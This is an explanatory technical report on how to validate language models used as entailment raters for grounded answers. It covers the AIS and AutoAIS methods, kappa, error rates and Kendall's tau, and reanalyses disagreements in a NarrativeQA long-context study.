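# Validating LLM entailment raters for the factual correctness of grounded answers

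## What is an entailment rater, and what is it checked against?

An entailment rater is a language model that reads a source text, a question and an answer, and reports whether the source supports the answer. Developers use these raters to score other AI systems, mainly ones that answer from documents, such as a search engine that writes a reply and cites web pages, or a model that reads a whole novel and answers questions about its plot. People can do the same job, but they are slower and have to be paid. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites a cost of about one dollar for each example that a person labels. A model can rate thousands of answers unattended, but it can also be wrong, so developers need to check its verdicts against better evidence, which researchers call the ground truth, before relying on them.

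### A single item

*Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) studied systems that return an answer and a pointer to a Wikipedia paragraph. One question was when Clemson, an American university, last won the national championship in college football, and the system answered "2018". The paragraph it pointed to lists the years Clemson reached the final and records wins over Alabama in 2016 and 2018. An entailment rater receives the question, the answer and the paragraph, and should return "yes" here.

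The word "entailment" comes from natural language inference (NLI), an older language-processing task. *PROPSEGMENT* (Chen, Buthpitiya and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definition, which is that a premise entails a hypothesis if a person who reads the premise would most likely infer that the whole hypothesis is true. Entailment in this sense does not require formal proof. If the premise rules out some part of the hypothesis, the relation is contradiction, and if it leaves some part open, the relation is neutral. In the Clemson item, the premise is the paragraph, and the hypothesis is the question and answer joined into one statement, "Clemson last won the championship in 2018".

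Attribution requires a source to fully support a statement, not just cover the same topic. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives an example of an answer that describes a Taylor series as a finite sum and cites a page that defines it as an infinite one. The page is on topic but does not support the claim.

### True, supported, or matching the reference

The Clemson question also comes with a reference answer, "2016", which somebody wrote in advance as the correct one. That was once correct but is now out of date, so anyone who compares the system's answer with the reference will mark it wrong, although the system's answer is true and the source supports it.

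An answer can also be true and match the reference while the source contradicts it. Yue and colleagues built test items by altering passages. In one, the question is which apostle had a thorn in his side, the answer is "Paul", and the passage is an encyclopedia entry in which they replaced Paul's name with John's. The table shows both items, each with a second answer added for contrast. Answers in the Clemson rows are marked true or false as of October 2021, the date of the Wikipedia snapshot.

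| Item | Answer | True in the world | Supported by the source | Matches the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemson, original paragraph | 2018 | yes | yes | no |
| Clemson, original paragraph | 2016 | no | no | yes |
| Apostle, altered passage | Paul | yes | no | yes |
| Apostle, altered passage | John | no | yes | no |

An entailment rater judges only whether a source supports a claim. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) notes in a footnote that attribution does not entail correctness, because the source itself may be wrong. Support also doesn't show that a system chose a good source. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), a claim counts as supported if the page it cites entails it, so a system can score well while citing the wrong pages.

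This narrowness is deliberate. Bohnet, Tran and colleagues argue that judging whether a claim is factual is extremely hard for all but the simplest claims, whereas a reader who can see the source can decide how far to trust it. The distinction between "supported by the source" and "factually correct" matters less in some settings. When a question is about the plot of a novel, the novel determines the correct answer, so the two phrases mean nearly the same thing. That is probably why papers on book questions use them almost interchangeably, but doing so is risky in other settings.

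### AIS and AutoAIS

Entailment raters imitate a human procedure called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a statement s as attributable to a source P if an ordinary hearer would agree with "According to P, s".

Most of Rashkin and colleagues' formal definition is about how to determine s, the statement being rated. In their running example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". That sentence can't be checked without its context, so the rater tests a full paraphrase, that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released. The source gives Harrison's date of birth (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) but not his age. The statement still passes because a reader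 can work out his age from the dates. Raters have to judge how much arithmetic and background knowledge a reader may use, and Rashkin and colleagues expect them to differ.

Bohnet, Tran and colleagues turned this into two questions for human raters, who see the question, the answer and the passage:

1. Can the rater interpret all of the information in the answer?
2. Does the passage fully support all of that information?

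An item is attributable only if both answers are yes. Five people rate each item, and the majority decides. A system's AIS score is the share of test questions on which the majority found its answer attributable. In the original procedure of Rashkin and colleagues, raters answer the first question before they see the source, because people who can see the source use it to make sense of an unclear answer and then rate the answer as if it had been clear.

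AutoAIS puts a model in the human's place. Gao and colleagues introduced it with a trained NLI classifier, which takes a piece of evidence e and a sentence s and returns a probability, NLI(e, s), that the first entails the second. For a text y and a set of evidence snippets A, the score is

AutoAIS(y, A) = average over sentences s in y of [ maximum over snippets e in A of NLI(e, s) ].

This formula gives each sentence the score of its single best snippet, so it cannot combine two snippets to support one sentence, as a human rater may. Bohnet, Tran and colleagues gave the question, answer and passage together to a classifier with 11 billion parameters, and counted a probability of 0.5 or more as "attributable". Classifiers of this sort are still used, for example in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, which applies the same cut-off.

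The later version replaces the trained classifier with a general-purpose language model and a written instruction. Yue and colleagues tried this in 2023 with models including ChatGPT and GPT-4. Bohnet, Swersky and colleagues (2024), who coined the term "entailment rater", applied the method to whole books in *Long-Span Question-Answering*. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro the entire text, a question and an answer, and had it return "yes" or "no" with verbatim passages as evidence.

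Neither version includes the first AIS question. Gao and colleagues partly make up for this by rewriting each sentence to stand alone before scoring it. Without this step, an answer too garbled for a person to interpret goes straight to the support question, and the model may guess at its meaning, as a forgiving human would.

### Why the rater itself needs checking

A system's AutoAIS score is an average of the rater's verdicts, so the rater's errors affect the score directly. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers and the source supports 700 of them. If the rater wrongly accepts 60 of the 300 unsupported answers and wrongly rejects 20 of the supported ones, it accepts 740 in total, and the score is 74% instead of 70%. If it wrongly rejects 60 supported answers instead of 20, the errors cancel and the score is exactly 70%, even though 120 verdicts are wrong. A score that looks correct is therefore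 poor evidence that the rater works, and validation also has to compare verdicts item by item, using the measures covered in the next section.

A rater's errors distort comparisons between systems if they affect some systems more than others. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) lists known faults of models that grade other models: they favour their own output, respond to irrelevant features such as length, and give inconsistent verdicts on repeated runs. For example, a rater biased towards long answers will inflate the scores of systems that write them.

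A rater also cannot reliably evaluate a system that uses it to select passages. The system will select some passages that the rater wrongly accepts, and the same rater cannot reveal those mistakes. Bohnet, Tran and colleagues built variants that used AutoAIS to pick the best passage for each answer, and reported only human scores for them.

### Three kinds of ground truth

The most direct check is to compare the rater's judgments with those of people who read the source. Those people's judgments depend on which text the researchers show them. In the retrieval-augmented generation track of TREC, a long-running evaluation of search systems backed by the US standards institute NIST, systems search for passages and then write an answer that cites them. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that NIST's assessors compare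 each sentence with only the first passage it cites, so they will not know if only the second supports it.

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) describes two conditions for the assessors. In one, they saw the sentence and the passage. In the other, they also saw a language model's label and used it as a starting point. Labels from the second condition are presumably cheaper to collect, but they are not independent of the model. Length also limits human checking. *Les Misérables* is about 732,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process), and few raters will read it to mark an answer.

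Reference answers avoid that problem, since whoever applies them need not open the source. The crudest method is exact string matching, under which "Julie Kavner" fails because the reference is "Julie Deborah Kavner". A person or a model can apply the reference more sensibly. This report uses "ground-truth rater" for anyone or anything that judges an answer with the reference in hand. Bohnet, Swersky and colleagues built theirs from GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model receives the question, the reference and the proposed answer, with an instruction to take the reference as true and to accept only answers that are very similar to it and do not contradict it. It never sees the book. (Confusingly, the paper labels these raters "AutoAIS" as well, although no source text is involved.)

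A reference cannot capture all the other answers that the source would support. For the question of where the tea in the Boston Tea Party came from, Bohnet, Tran and colleagues found "England" and "East India Company" among the references. The system answered "China", which the passage it cited supports. They doubt that anyone could write down enough references to cover such cases. Yue and colleagues use a related method to create their altered items. They start from a question with a known answer and change the answer or the passage, so they know the label without asking anyone.

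The third kind is labels from another model, usually a larger one, or from several models together. *FACTUM* (2026), a paper on detecting false citations, takes its ground truth from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with people checking a sample of 100 judgements. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* uses a council of six language models. A model labeller can read everything the rater reads, which most human raters won't do. But it has no more access to the truth than the rater does. If both models misread a passage in the same way, they will agree, and the validation will count their mistake as a success.

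### What gets a verdict, and which verdicts are possible

The unit of judgement may be the whole answer, a sentence or a single claim. Rashkin and colleagues had people judge the whole output, reasoning that one unsupported span makes all of it unsupported. Bohnet, Swersky and colleagues do the same with answers about books. Gao and colleagues moved to judging sentences, as does TREC. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) justifies this choice on the grounds that a sentence typically holds one coherent statement and is short enough to verify.

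Chen and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the informative sentences in news and Wikipedia text contain more than one proposition, so a source can support one part of a sentence without supporting the rest. Their example sentence says that the Andy Warhol Museum "in his hometown, Pittsburgh" holds an extensive permanent collection of art. A biography of Warhol supports the part about his hometown but doesn't mention the museum or its collection. When they compared pairs of documents on the same subject, 46% of the sentences in one had at least some support in the other, and in 74% of those cases the support was only partial.

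An answer can be split into claims that are rated separately. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) defines an atomic claim as the smallest span that makes an independently checkable assertion, and scores each claim twice, once for whether it could have come from the supplied text and once for whether it is correct. The two scores distinguish a model that misreads its source from one that adds false material of its own. However, splitting the answer is an extra step that can introduce errors.

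The score also depends on the unit being judged. If one claim is false in an answer with four sentences and ten claims, the answer scores 0% as a whole, 75% by sentence and 90% by claim.

Label sets also differ. AIS uses two labels, as does the rater prompt in *SEVA* (2026), where the claim that a study had 500 participants from 12 countries is "not attributable" to a source with 500 volunteers from 8 nations. At TREC the same claim would get "partial support", the middle of three grades, because the 500 is right. TREC weights full, partial and no support as 1, 0.5 and 0. Upadhyay and colleagues score an example answer with three sentences, the first partially supported by its passage, the second fully supported and the third without a citation. The weights add up to 1.5, so the weighted precision is 0.75 (1.5 divided by two citations) and the weighted recall is 0.5 (1.5 divided by three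 sentences).

Yue and colleagues also use three labels, but theirs are attributable, extrapolatory (the source has too little information) and contradictory. These describe the type of failure rather than the degree of support, so researchers cannot simply check a three-way rater from one project against three-way labels from another. Chen and colleagues began with a similar set and merged its labels into two for their entailment task, because contradictions made up only 0.2% of their raters' labels.

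A researcher who reduces TREC's grades to yes or no has to decide how to count "partial". Under the AIS rule it is a no, because the source must support everything. A more lenient researcher may count it as a yes, and so report a higher share of supported answers from the same judgements.

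## Which measures show whether a rater is reliable?

Comparing a rater with the ground truth item by item gives four counts: the supported answers it accepts and rejects, and the unsupported answers it accepts and rejects. The usual item-level measures combine these counts but weight wrong acceptances and wrong rejections differently, so a rater can score well on one measure and poorly on another.

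Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers and the source supports 800 of them. Rater A is lenient and accepts 760 of the supported answers, but also 80 of the 200 unsupported ones. Rater B is strict and rejects all 200 unsupported answers, but also 120 supported ones. The third rater is a program that always returns "yes".

| Measure | Question it answers | Rater A | Rater B | Always yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
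| Agreement rate | How often does the verdict match the ground truth? | 88% | 88% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | How much better is that than chance? | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | What share of supported answers does the rater accept? | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| True negative rate (TNR) | What share of unsupported answers does it reject? | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | How well does it separate supported from unsupported answers? | 0.775 | 0.925 | 0.50 |
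| F1, "supported" | How closely do its "yes" verdicts match the supported answers? | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| F1, "unsupported" | How closely do its "no" verdicts match the unsupported answers? | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0 |
| Reported share supported | What score does the system get? (The true value is 80%.) | 84% | 68% | 100% |

One more measure, Kendall's tau, applies only when there are several systems to rank.

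### Agreement rate and Cohen's kappa

The agreement rate is the number of correct verdicts divided by the number of items. A system's reported score cannot differ from its true score by more than the share of items the rater gets wrong. Both raters get 12% of the items wrong. Rater B's errors all go in the same direction, so the score it gives is off by the full 12 points. Rater A wrongly accepts 80 items and wrongly rejects 40, and because these errors partly cancel, the score it gives is only 4 points too high.

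The weakness of the agreement rate is that it is easy to score well when one label is common. Always answering "yes" gets 80% here without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each assigned labels at random in the proportions they actually used. Rater A labels 84% of the answers "yes", and the ground truth label is "yes" for 80%. By chance, both labels would be "yes" on 0.84 × 0.80 = 67.2% of items and "no" on 0.16 × 0.20 = 3.2%, so chance agreement is 70.4%. Observed agreement is 88%, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704), or about 0.59. For the rater that always says "yes", chance agreement and observed agreement are both 80%, so kappa is 0. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier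 to interpret through disagreements. Rater A disagrees with the ground truth on 12% of items, about 41% of the 29.6% expected by chance, and kappa is 1 minus that fraction.

Gaps of this size occur in practice. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found larger gaps when 21 models chose the better of two chatbot answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.51. But the agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie. With only two equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, so chance probably explains only part of Gemini's gap.

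Kappa also depends on the mix of labels, which can change how raters rank. Suppose the source supports 95% of the answers instead of 80%, and each rater keeps the same TPR and TNR. Rater A's agreement rises to 93% while its kappa falls to 0.44. Rater B's kappa falls further, to 0.36, so rater A now has the higher kappa even though only the mix of labels has changed.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out for this reason, since its validation sets are skewed by design. One of its replacements is PABAK, a version of kappa that fixes chance agreement at 50% when there are two labels. PABAK then equals twice the agreement rate minus 1. It is 0.76 for both raters in the example and 0.60 for a rater that always outputs "yes". Unlike kappa, PABAK doesn't collapse when labels are skewed, but it adds no information beyond the agreement rate.

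Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, object to kappa for a different reason. Kappa computes chance agreement from each rater's own proportions, so it adjusts for the difference between them, which is part of what a validator wants to detect. They prefer Scott's pi, which averages the two raters' proportions before computing chance agreement. Using pi changes the values for raters A and B by less than 0.01, but a rater that always says "yes" scores −0.11 instead of 0.

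*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) raises the more basic objection that kappa measures consistency between two annotators, either of whom may be wrong, whereas someone validating a rater against known labels only needs to count its errors. This seems right for test items whose labels are known by construction, like the altered passages of Yue and colleagues. It is less convincing when the label is one person's reading of a passage, and kappa still seems worth reporting then.

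Both measures treat labels as unordered, so confusing "full support" with "no support" counts the same as confusing it with "partial support". For graded labels, *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) uses Spearman's correlation, which compares how two raters order the items and is 1 when the orders are identical. The paper also shows that a rater's kappa on one task is a poor predictor of its kappa on another. GPT-4o's kappa against human labels ranged from 0.84 on one dataset to −0.24 on another.

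Developers sometimes run a rater several times and report how often it agrees with itself. This is useful, but a rater that always answers "yes" would also agree with itself every time. Norman and colleagues found that two models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave almost the same verdicts on every run but clearly favoured answers in one position over the other.

### Error rates for each label

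TPR and TNR keep the two kinds of error apart:

- TPR = supported answers accepted / all supported answers
- TNR = unsupported answers rejected / all unsupported answers

Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the rater accepts, and specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. Each is calculated from only one kind of answer, so neither changes when the mix of correct and incorrect answers changes, provided the answers of each kind stay equally hard to judge. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. It is 0.5 for any rater that ignores its input, including one that always outputs "yes".

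Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for choosing between raters, citing an example from their work at Meta. Two models checked 1,000 responses for safety violations, which 8.3% of the responses contained. The first model caught 76% of the violations and passed 85% of the harmless responses, while the second caught 57% and passed 92%. Because harmless responses are so common, the second model has higher plain accuracy (0.90 to 0.85) despite missing more violations, but the first has higher balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75).

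They also simulated 100,000 choices among three raters, to see which measure most often led to the rater that ranked five systems most accurately. Choosing by balanced accuracy found this rater 75% of the time, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1 on a single label. The simulation drew each rater's error rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so many of the raters were worse than guessing. The gaps between measures might be quite different among the decent raters that developers choose between.

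Two raters can have the same balanced accuracy but make very different errors. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, compared five entailment raters on datasets where people had labelled whether a document supports a claim. On one dataset, ExpertQA, GPT-4 Turbo correctly identified 68% of supported claims (TPR) and 53% of unsupported ones (TNR). The smaller Bespoke-7B had nearly the reverse rates and the same balanced accuracy. If the source supported half of a system's claims, GPT-4 Turbo would report about 58% as supported and Bespoke-7B about 43%. Godbole and Jia therefore ask for both error rates alongside balanced accuracy.

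F1 is an alternative that many papers report. For a given label it is

F1 = 2 × (items the rater gives the label that truly have it) / (items the rater gives the label + items that truly have it).

Rater A's F1 for "supported" is 2 × 760 / (840 + 800) = 0.93. Vanbelle and colleagues call this quantity "specific agreement" and show that the overall agreement rate is an average of the two F1 scores, weighted by how common each label is. In rater A's 88% agreement, the "supported" F1 has a weight of 82% and the "unsupported" F1 only 18%, so the overall rate can hide poor performance on unsupported answers. Reporting F1 for "supported" alone can hide it too, because the formula leaves out correct rejections. On that measure, a rater that always says "yes" scores 0.89, while rater B, which makes no wrong acceptances, scores 0.92.

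Estimating TNR takes a fair number of unsupported answers, and these are often scarce. If a validator checks 100 answers and 80 are supported, only 20 can be used to estimate TNR. A rater that rejects 12 of them has a measured TNR of 0.60, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.78. In the simulations by Collot and colleagues, adding labels improved the choice of rater up to about 1,000 to 2,000 labels and made little difference beyond that.

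### How the score depends on the answers

A system's reported score follows from the two error rates and the true share of supported answers, p. The rater accepts a fraction TPR of the supported answers, which make up a share p of the total. It also accepts a fraction 1 − TNR of the unsupported answers, which make up the remaining 1 − p. So

reported share = TPR × p + (1 − TNR) × (1 − p).

For rater A this is 0.95p + 0.40(1 − p), or 0.40 + 0.55p. For rater B it is simply 0.85p.

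| True share supported | Rater A reports | Error (points) | Rater B reports | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | +13 | 51% | −9 |
| 80% | 84% | +4 | 68% | −12 |
| 89% | 89% | 0 | 76% | −13 |
| 95% | 92% | −3 | 81% | −14 |
| 100% | 95% | −5 | 85% | −15 |

Rater A overestimates a system's share of supported answers by 13 points when the true share is 60%, is about right at 89%, and underestimates it above that. The rater has many chances to accept an unsupported answer when there are many of them, but when nearly all answers are supported, almost the only mistake it can make is to reject a supported one. It therefore makes no sense to report rater A's bias without saying which answers it judged.

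Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the point where the bias changes sign. The wrong acceptances, (1 − TNR)(1 − p), have to equal the wrong rejections, (1 − TPR)p, which happens at

p = (1 − TNR) / (2 − TPR − TNR).

Rater A's bias changes sign when the true share of supported answers is 0.40 / 0.45, or 0.89. In Lee and colleagues' example, with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7, the bias changes sign at 0.75. For rater B the sign change is at 0, so it underestimates the share for every system with any supported answers.

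Errors that cancel on one sample may therefore not cancel on another. Rater A looks unbiased on a sample with 89% supported answers, but developers who use it on a weaker system with only 60% supported answers will get a score that is far too high. If they know the rater's TPR and TNR, they can anticipate this error and correct the score by inverting the formula.

### Comparing systems

Developers often care less about a system's exact score than about whether it beats another system. If a rater has the same error rates on both, subtracting one reported share from the other gives

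reported difference = (TPR + TNR − 1) × true difference.

The factor in brackets, called Youden's J, is 0.55 for rater A and 0.85 for rater B. If two systems have 60% and 80% of their answers supported, rater A reports 73% and 84%, a gap of 11 points instead of 20, and rater B reports 51% and 68%, a gap of 17. Rater B is better at telling the two systems apart, even though its score for the better system is much further from the true value. J equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, which is why Collot and colleagues favour balanced accuracy for telling systems apart.

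Shrinkage matters most when the true difference is small. Suppose 75% of one system's answers and 80% of another's are supported, and each system answers a separate set of 1,000 questions. With perfect labels, the 5-point gap is about 2.7 times its standard error, and most researchers would accept it as real. Rater A's labels reduce the gap to 2.75 points, about 1.6 standard errors, which most would treat as noise.

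As long as J is positive, though, shrinkage does not change the order, so a rater can rank systems correctly even when its absolute scores are wrong. Thakur and colleagues found this with raters that checked trivia answers against reference answers. Mistral 7B, a small open model, scored all nine systems 5 to 18 points higher than people did. A string check, which accepts any answer that contains a reference answer, scored them all 10 to 22 points lower. Both ranked the systems in nearly the same order as people, with Spearman correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. That was about as well as GPT-4 Turbo ranked them, and its scores were within 5 points of the human ones. Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Judging the Judges*, report a similar pattern across 42 sets of model-written labels for search results. Many of the sets preserved the order of the systems but produced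 different absolute scores.

The usual measure of ranking quality is Kendall's tau. It takes every pair of systems and checks whether the rater and the ground truth agree on which is better:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. This version is for rankings without ties; *DV-World* (2026), a benchmark for data-visualisation agents, gives one that adjusts for them. The share of pairs in the wrong order, (1 − tau) / 2, is easier to interpret. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five models' rankings of nine systems with a ranking from human votes. Two models reached a tau of 0.889, which means 2 of the 36 pairs of systems were in the wrong order. Two others reached 0.667, or 6 wrong pairs, and the last reached 0.167, or 15.

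Tau can be high while many individual verdicts are wrong, because errors average out over a system's answers. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, GPT-4o and the assessors working from scratch gave the same grade to only 56% of items, but tau between their system rankings was above 0.79. A high tau is therefore enough for choosing a system, but it doesn't show that a user can trust the rater's verdict on whether a particular answer is supported.

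A high tau can also come from easy comparisons. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) re-examined a tau of 0.89 between rankings of 75 search systems based on human and model judgements. Tau fell to 0.84 without the 15 weakest systems, which any rater could have identified. At 0.84, about 8% of pairs are in the wrong order. Tau also doesn't show how large the error is for an individual system, such as one that scored 0.81 with the model's judgements and 0.63 with people's.

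Tau is not very informative when there are few systems. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, every model's tau was within the range that randomly placed errors would produce, so nine systems were too few to show whether a model favoured some of them. Godbole and Jia consider rank correlations unreliable on the datasets they used, which cover at most six systems each.

The shrinkage formula also assumes that a rater's error rates are the same for every system. If they differ, the rater can rank a worse system above a better one. Suppose rater A's TNR is 0.60 on a system with 80% supported answers but only 0.30 on a rival with 75%, perhaps because the rival's false statements share more wording with the source. Rater A would then give the better system a score of 84% and the rival 89%.

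There is good evidence that error rates vary like this. In the trivia data of Thakur and colleagues, people gave two chat versions of Llama 2 almost the same score, 56.0% and 56.5%. JudgeLM, a model trained specifically for judging, gave them 63.75% and 48%. A rater with the same TPR and TNR for both models would be very unlikely to produce both figures by chance. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured the variation directly on biology questions. As the rater, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's, and the second figure is not clearly different from guessing. Fiedler therefore recommends estimating J separately for each system before trusting a comparison. This takes more labels because each system needs its own checked sample of supported and unsupported answers.

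## How does a rater that reads the whole book compare with reference answers?

Checked samples are hardest to collect when the source is a whole book, so in *Long-Span Question-Answering* Bohnet and colleagues used reference answers that people had already written. One rater judged a model's answers using the full text of a book or film script, while two others judged the same answers using the references without the text. The full-text rater accepted more answers. The researchers read ten of the disagreements and judged the references to be at fault in nine, which would make the rater more reliable than the references. Their examples support part of that conclusion, but ten is a small sample and several of the examples are doubtful.

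### Where the reference answers came from

The questions come from NarrativeQA, a set of 46,765 questions about 1,567 books and film scripts. To build it, Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017, *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*) took books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and scraped the scripts from the web. They matched each text by title to a plot summary on Wikipedia, and paid crowd workers to write questions and answers from the summary alone. Working from summaries saved a great deal of reading, since stories average about 60,000 tokens and summaries about 650. It also kept workers from writing questions that a single sentence of the story could answer. Other workers then answered each question from the same summary, which produced a second reference answer.

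Both references therefore depend on one summary. If the summary differs from the text, both will probably be wrong in the same way, and comparing them won't reveal the error. For example, Wikipedia summarizes the released film, while a script on the web may be an earlier draft. Matching by title can also pair a text with the summary of a different work. Kočiský and colleagues had people check that a text and its summary were both books or both films, but the checkers missed at least one remake.

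### The raters and their prompts

Bohnet and colleagues randomly sampled 500 questions from the NarrativeQA test set. Gemini 1.5 Pro read the whole text and answered each question in at most one sentence. GPT-4 Turbo answered the same questions from memory.

| Rater | Model | What it sees besides the question and answer | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-context rater | Gemini 1.5 Pro | The whole book or script | Whether the text directly supports the answer |
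| Ground-truth rater | GPT-4 Turbo | A reference answer | Whether the answer is correct if the reference is true |
| Ground-truth rater | Gemini 1.5 Pro | A reference answer | The same |

The ground-truth raters pass an answer if it closely matches either of the two references. This test is strict, since a true answer that gives another fact from the story should fail it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes the ideal rater of this type as one that follows the reference it receives. Such a rater will repeat any mistake in the reference.

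The full-context prompt ends with the start of the reply, which the model must continue with its verdict, so it quotes passages as evidence only afterwards. A person can use the passages to check the verdict, but the model does not work through them before giving it.

A manual inspection of 300 examples found that the ground-truth raters' verdicts agreed with the reference answers 95% of the time (95% confidence interval about 92% to 97%). This shows that the raters apply the references properly, but a rater that faithfully applies a wrong reference also counts as agreeing. The inspection did not cover the full-context rater.

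Newer models do this step about as well. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), the open model Qwen3-32B matched human labels on 92.67% of 300 items, and the human labellers also saw the reference. *DocScope* (2026) reports accuracy above 96% for every model it tried on 150 items. Short references can lead raters to reject correct answers, though. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) found 88.3% agreement with people on questions about Korean statutes. Most of the wrong rejections involved concise official answers, because the rater marked down responses that gave more specific detail. NarrativeQA's references average under five tokens, so they could cause the same errors.

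Bohnet and colleagues also tried two ground-truth raters that take less compute. One was a trained NLI classifier of the kind used in earlier AutoAIS work. The other converted the answer and the reference into vectors and measured the angle between them, which captures whether two texts are about similar things but is poor at distinguishing "three children" from "four children". Both agreed less with the GPT-4 Turbo rater than the language models did, so ranking them lower assumes that rater's verdicts are correct.

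### Ten disagreements

The two language-model ground-truth raters agreed strongly with each other and accepted close to 65% of Gemini's answers. The full-context rater accepted a larger share. We can't tell from the totals whether it was accepting unsupported answers or the references were causing the other raters to reject supported ones.

Bohnet and colleagues examined ten random answers that the full-context rater had accepted and the ground-truth raters had rejected. They judged the reference answers fully or partly incorrect in nine of the ten cases. The last column of the table gives a more cautious reading, based on the passages they printed.

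| Story | Question | Reference answer | Gemini's answer | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Point Break* (script) | How does Grommet die? | Falls while climbing | Shot during a bank robbery | Reference wrong |
| *Miami Vice* (script) | Where is the final gunfight? | Port of Miami | Indian River | Reference wrong for the script |
| *Phone Booth* (script) | What does the Caller shoot at? | A toy robot | The yellow pages | Reference wrong for the script |
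| *Beloved* (script) | How many children does Sethe have? | Three | Four | Depends on whether a dead child counts |
| *Dog Day Afternoon* (script) | Who fails to get Sonny to give himself up? | His mother | A detective | Both correct |
| *Rilla of Ingleside* | How old is Anne's youngest daughter? | 14, almost 15; or 15 | 19 | Depends on the point in the story |
| *The Shewing-up of Blanco Posnet* | What does Blanco's brother try to discuss? | Morality and judgement | A stolen horse | Both may be correct |
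| *The Sorrows of Satan* | What does Tempest do on seeing who Lucio really is? | Renounces evil | Faints | Unclear |
| *Venus in Furs* | Why is a man told to read a manuscript? | To cure his infatuation with cruel women | To learn from its owner's experience | Unclear |
| *Peter Pan in Kensington Gardens* | What does Peter think a pram is? | An animal | Something to sit in | Rater wrong |

The clearest case is *Point Break*, where the reference answers came from the summary of the 2015 remake, so nobody could have got them from the 1991 script. In the script, Grommet clutches his bleeding throat after an off-duty policeman opens fire during a bank robbery. In the remake, he falls to his death beside Angel Falls in Venezuela. The *Miami Vice* and *Phone Booth* references match Wikipedia's accounts of the films but not the scripts, perhaps because the stories changed in production.

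The *Rilla* item is different because the fault is in the question, which asks Rilla's age without specifying a time. She is almost 15 when the book opens and 19 towards the end, as she writes in her diary. Bohnet and colleagues call Gemini's "19" correct. It is correct for the end of the book, but the references are equally correct for the beginning.

In two other cases, the printed evidence doesn't establish that Gemini's answer is right. In the first, Gemini answered that Tempest "faints in terror and awe" when he learns that Lucio is Lucifer. The supporting passage is labelled as coming from the novel but is a paraphrase, and it describes Tempest as "frozen and mute", not as fainting. In the second, the passage from *Venus in Furs* is a conversation about a painting and doesn't mention the manuscript.

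The researchers acknowledge that the rater was wrong about the pram. Peter finds the pram under a tree and speaks to it politely in case it is alive. When he pushes it and it rolls away, he decides that it must be. "Something to sit in" describes a real pram but not what Peter believed it was, so the rater may have relied on general knowledge instead of the story.

On the printed evidence, the full-context rater was right to accept the answer in about seven of the ten examples. This count includes ambiguous questions, because an entailment rater should accept any answer the source supports. The reference is clearly wrong in only three examples, all of them film scripts. In most of the others, it is one of several acceptable answers, so correcting it would not help. A ground-truth rater would instead need a fuller list of answers or access to the text.

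### How much ten examples can show

Even if the researchers' count of nine out of ten is accepted, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 60% to 98%. The sample also covers only one kind of disagreement. Suppose, for illustration, that the full-context rater accepted 400 of the 500 answers and the ground-truth raters 325:

| | References accept | References reject | Total |
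|---|---|---|---|
| Full-context rater accepts | 305 | 95 | 400 |
| Full-context rater rejects | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 325 | 175 | 500 |

The ten examples would come from the group of 95. They provide no information about the 20 answers that only the full-context rater rejected, which is where its wrong rejections would show up. They also provide no information about answers on which all the raters made the same mistake.

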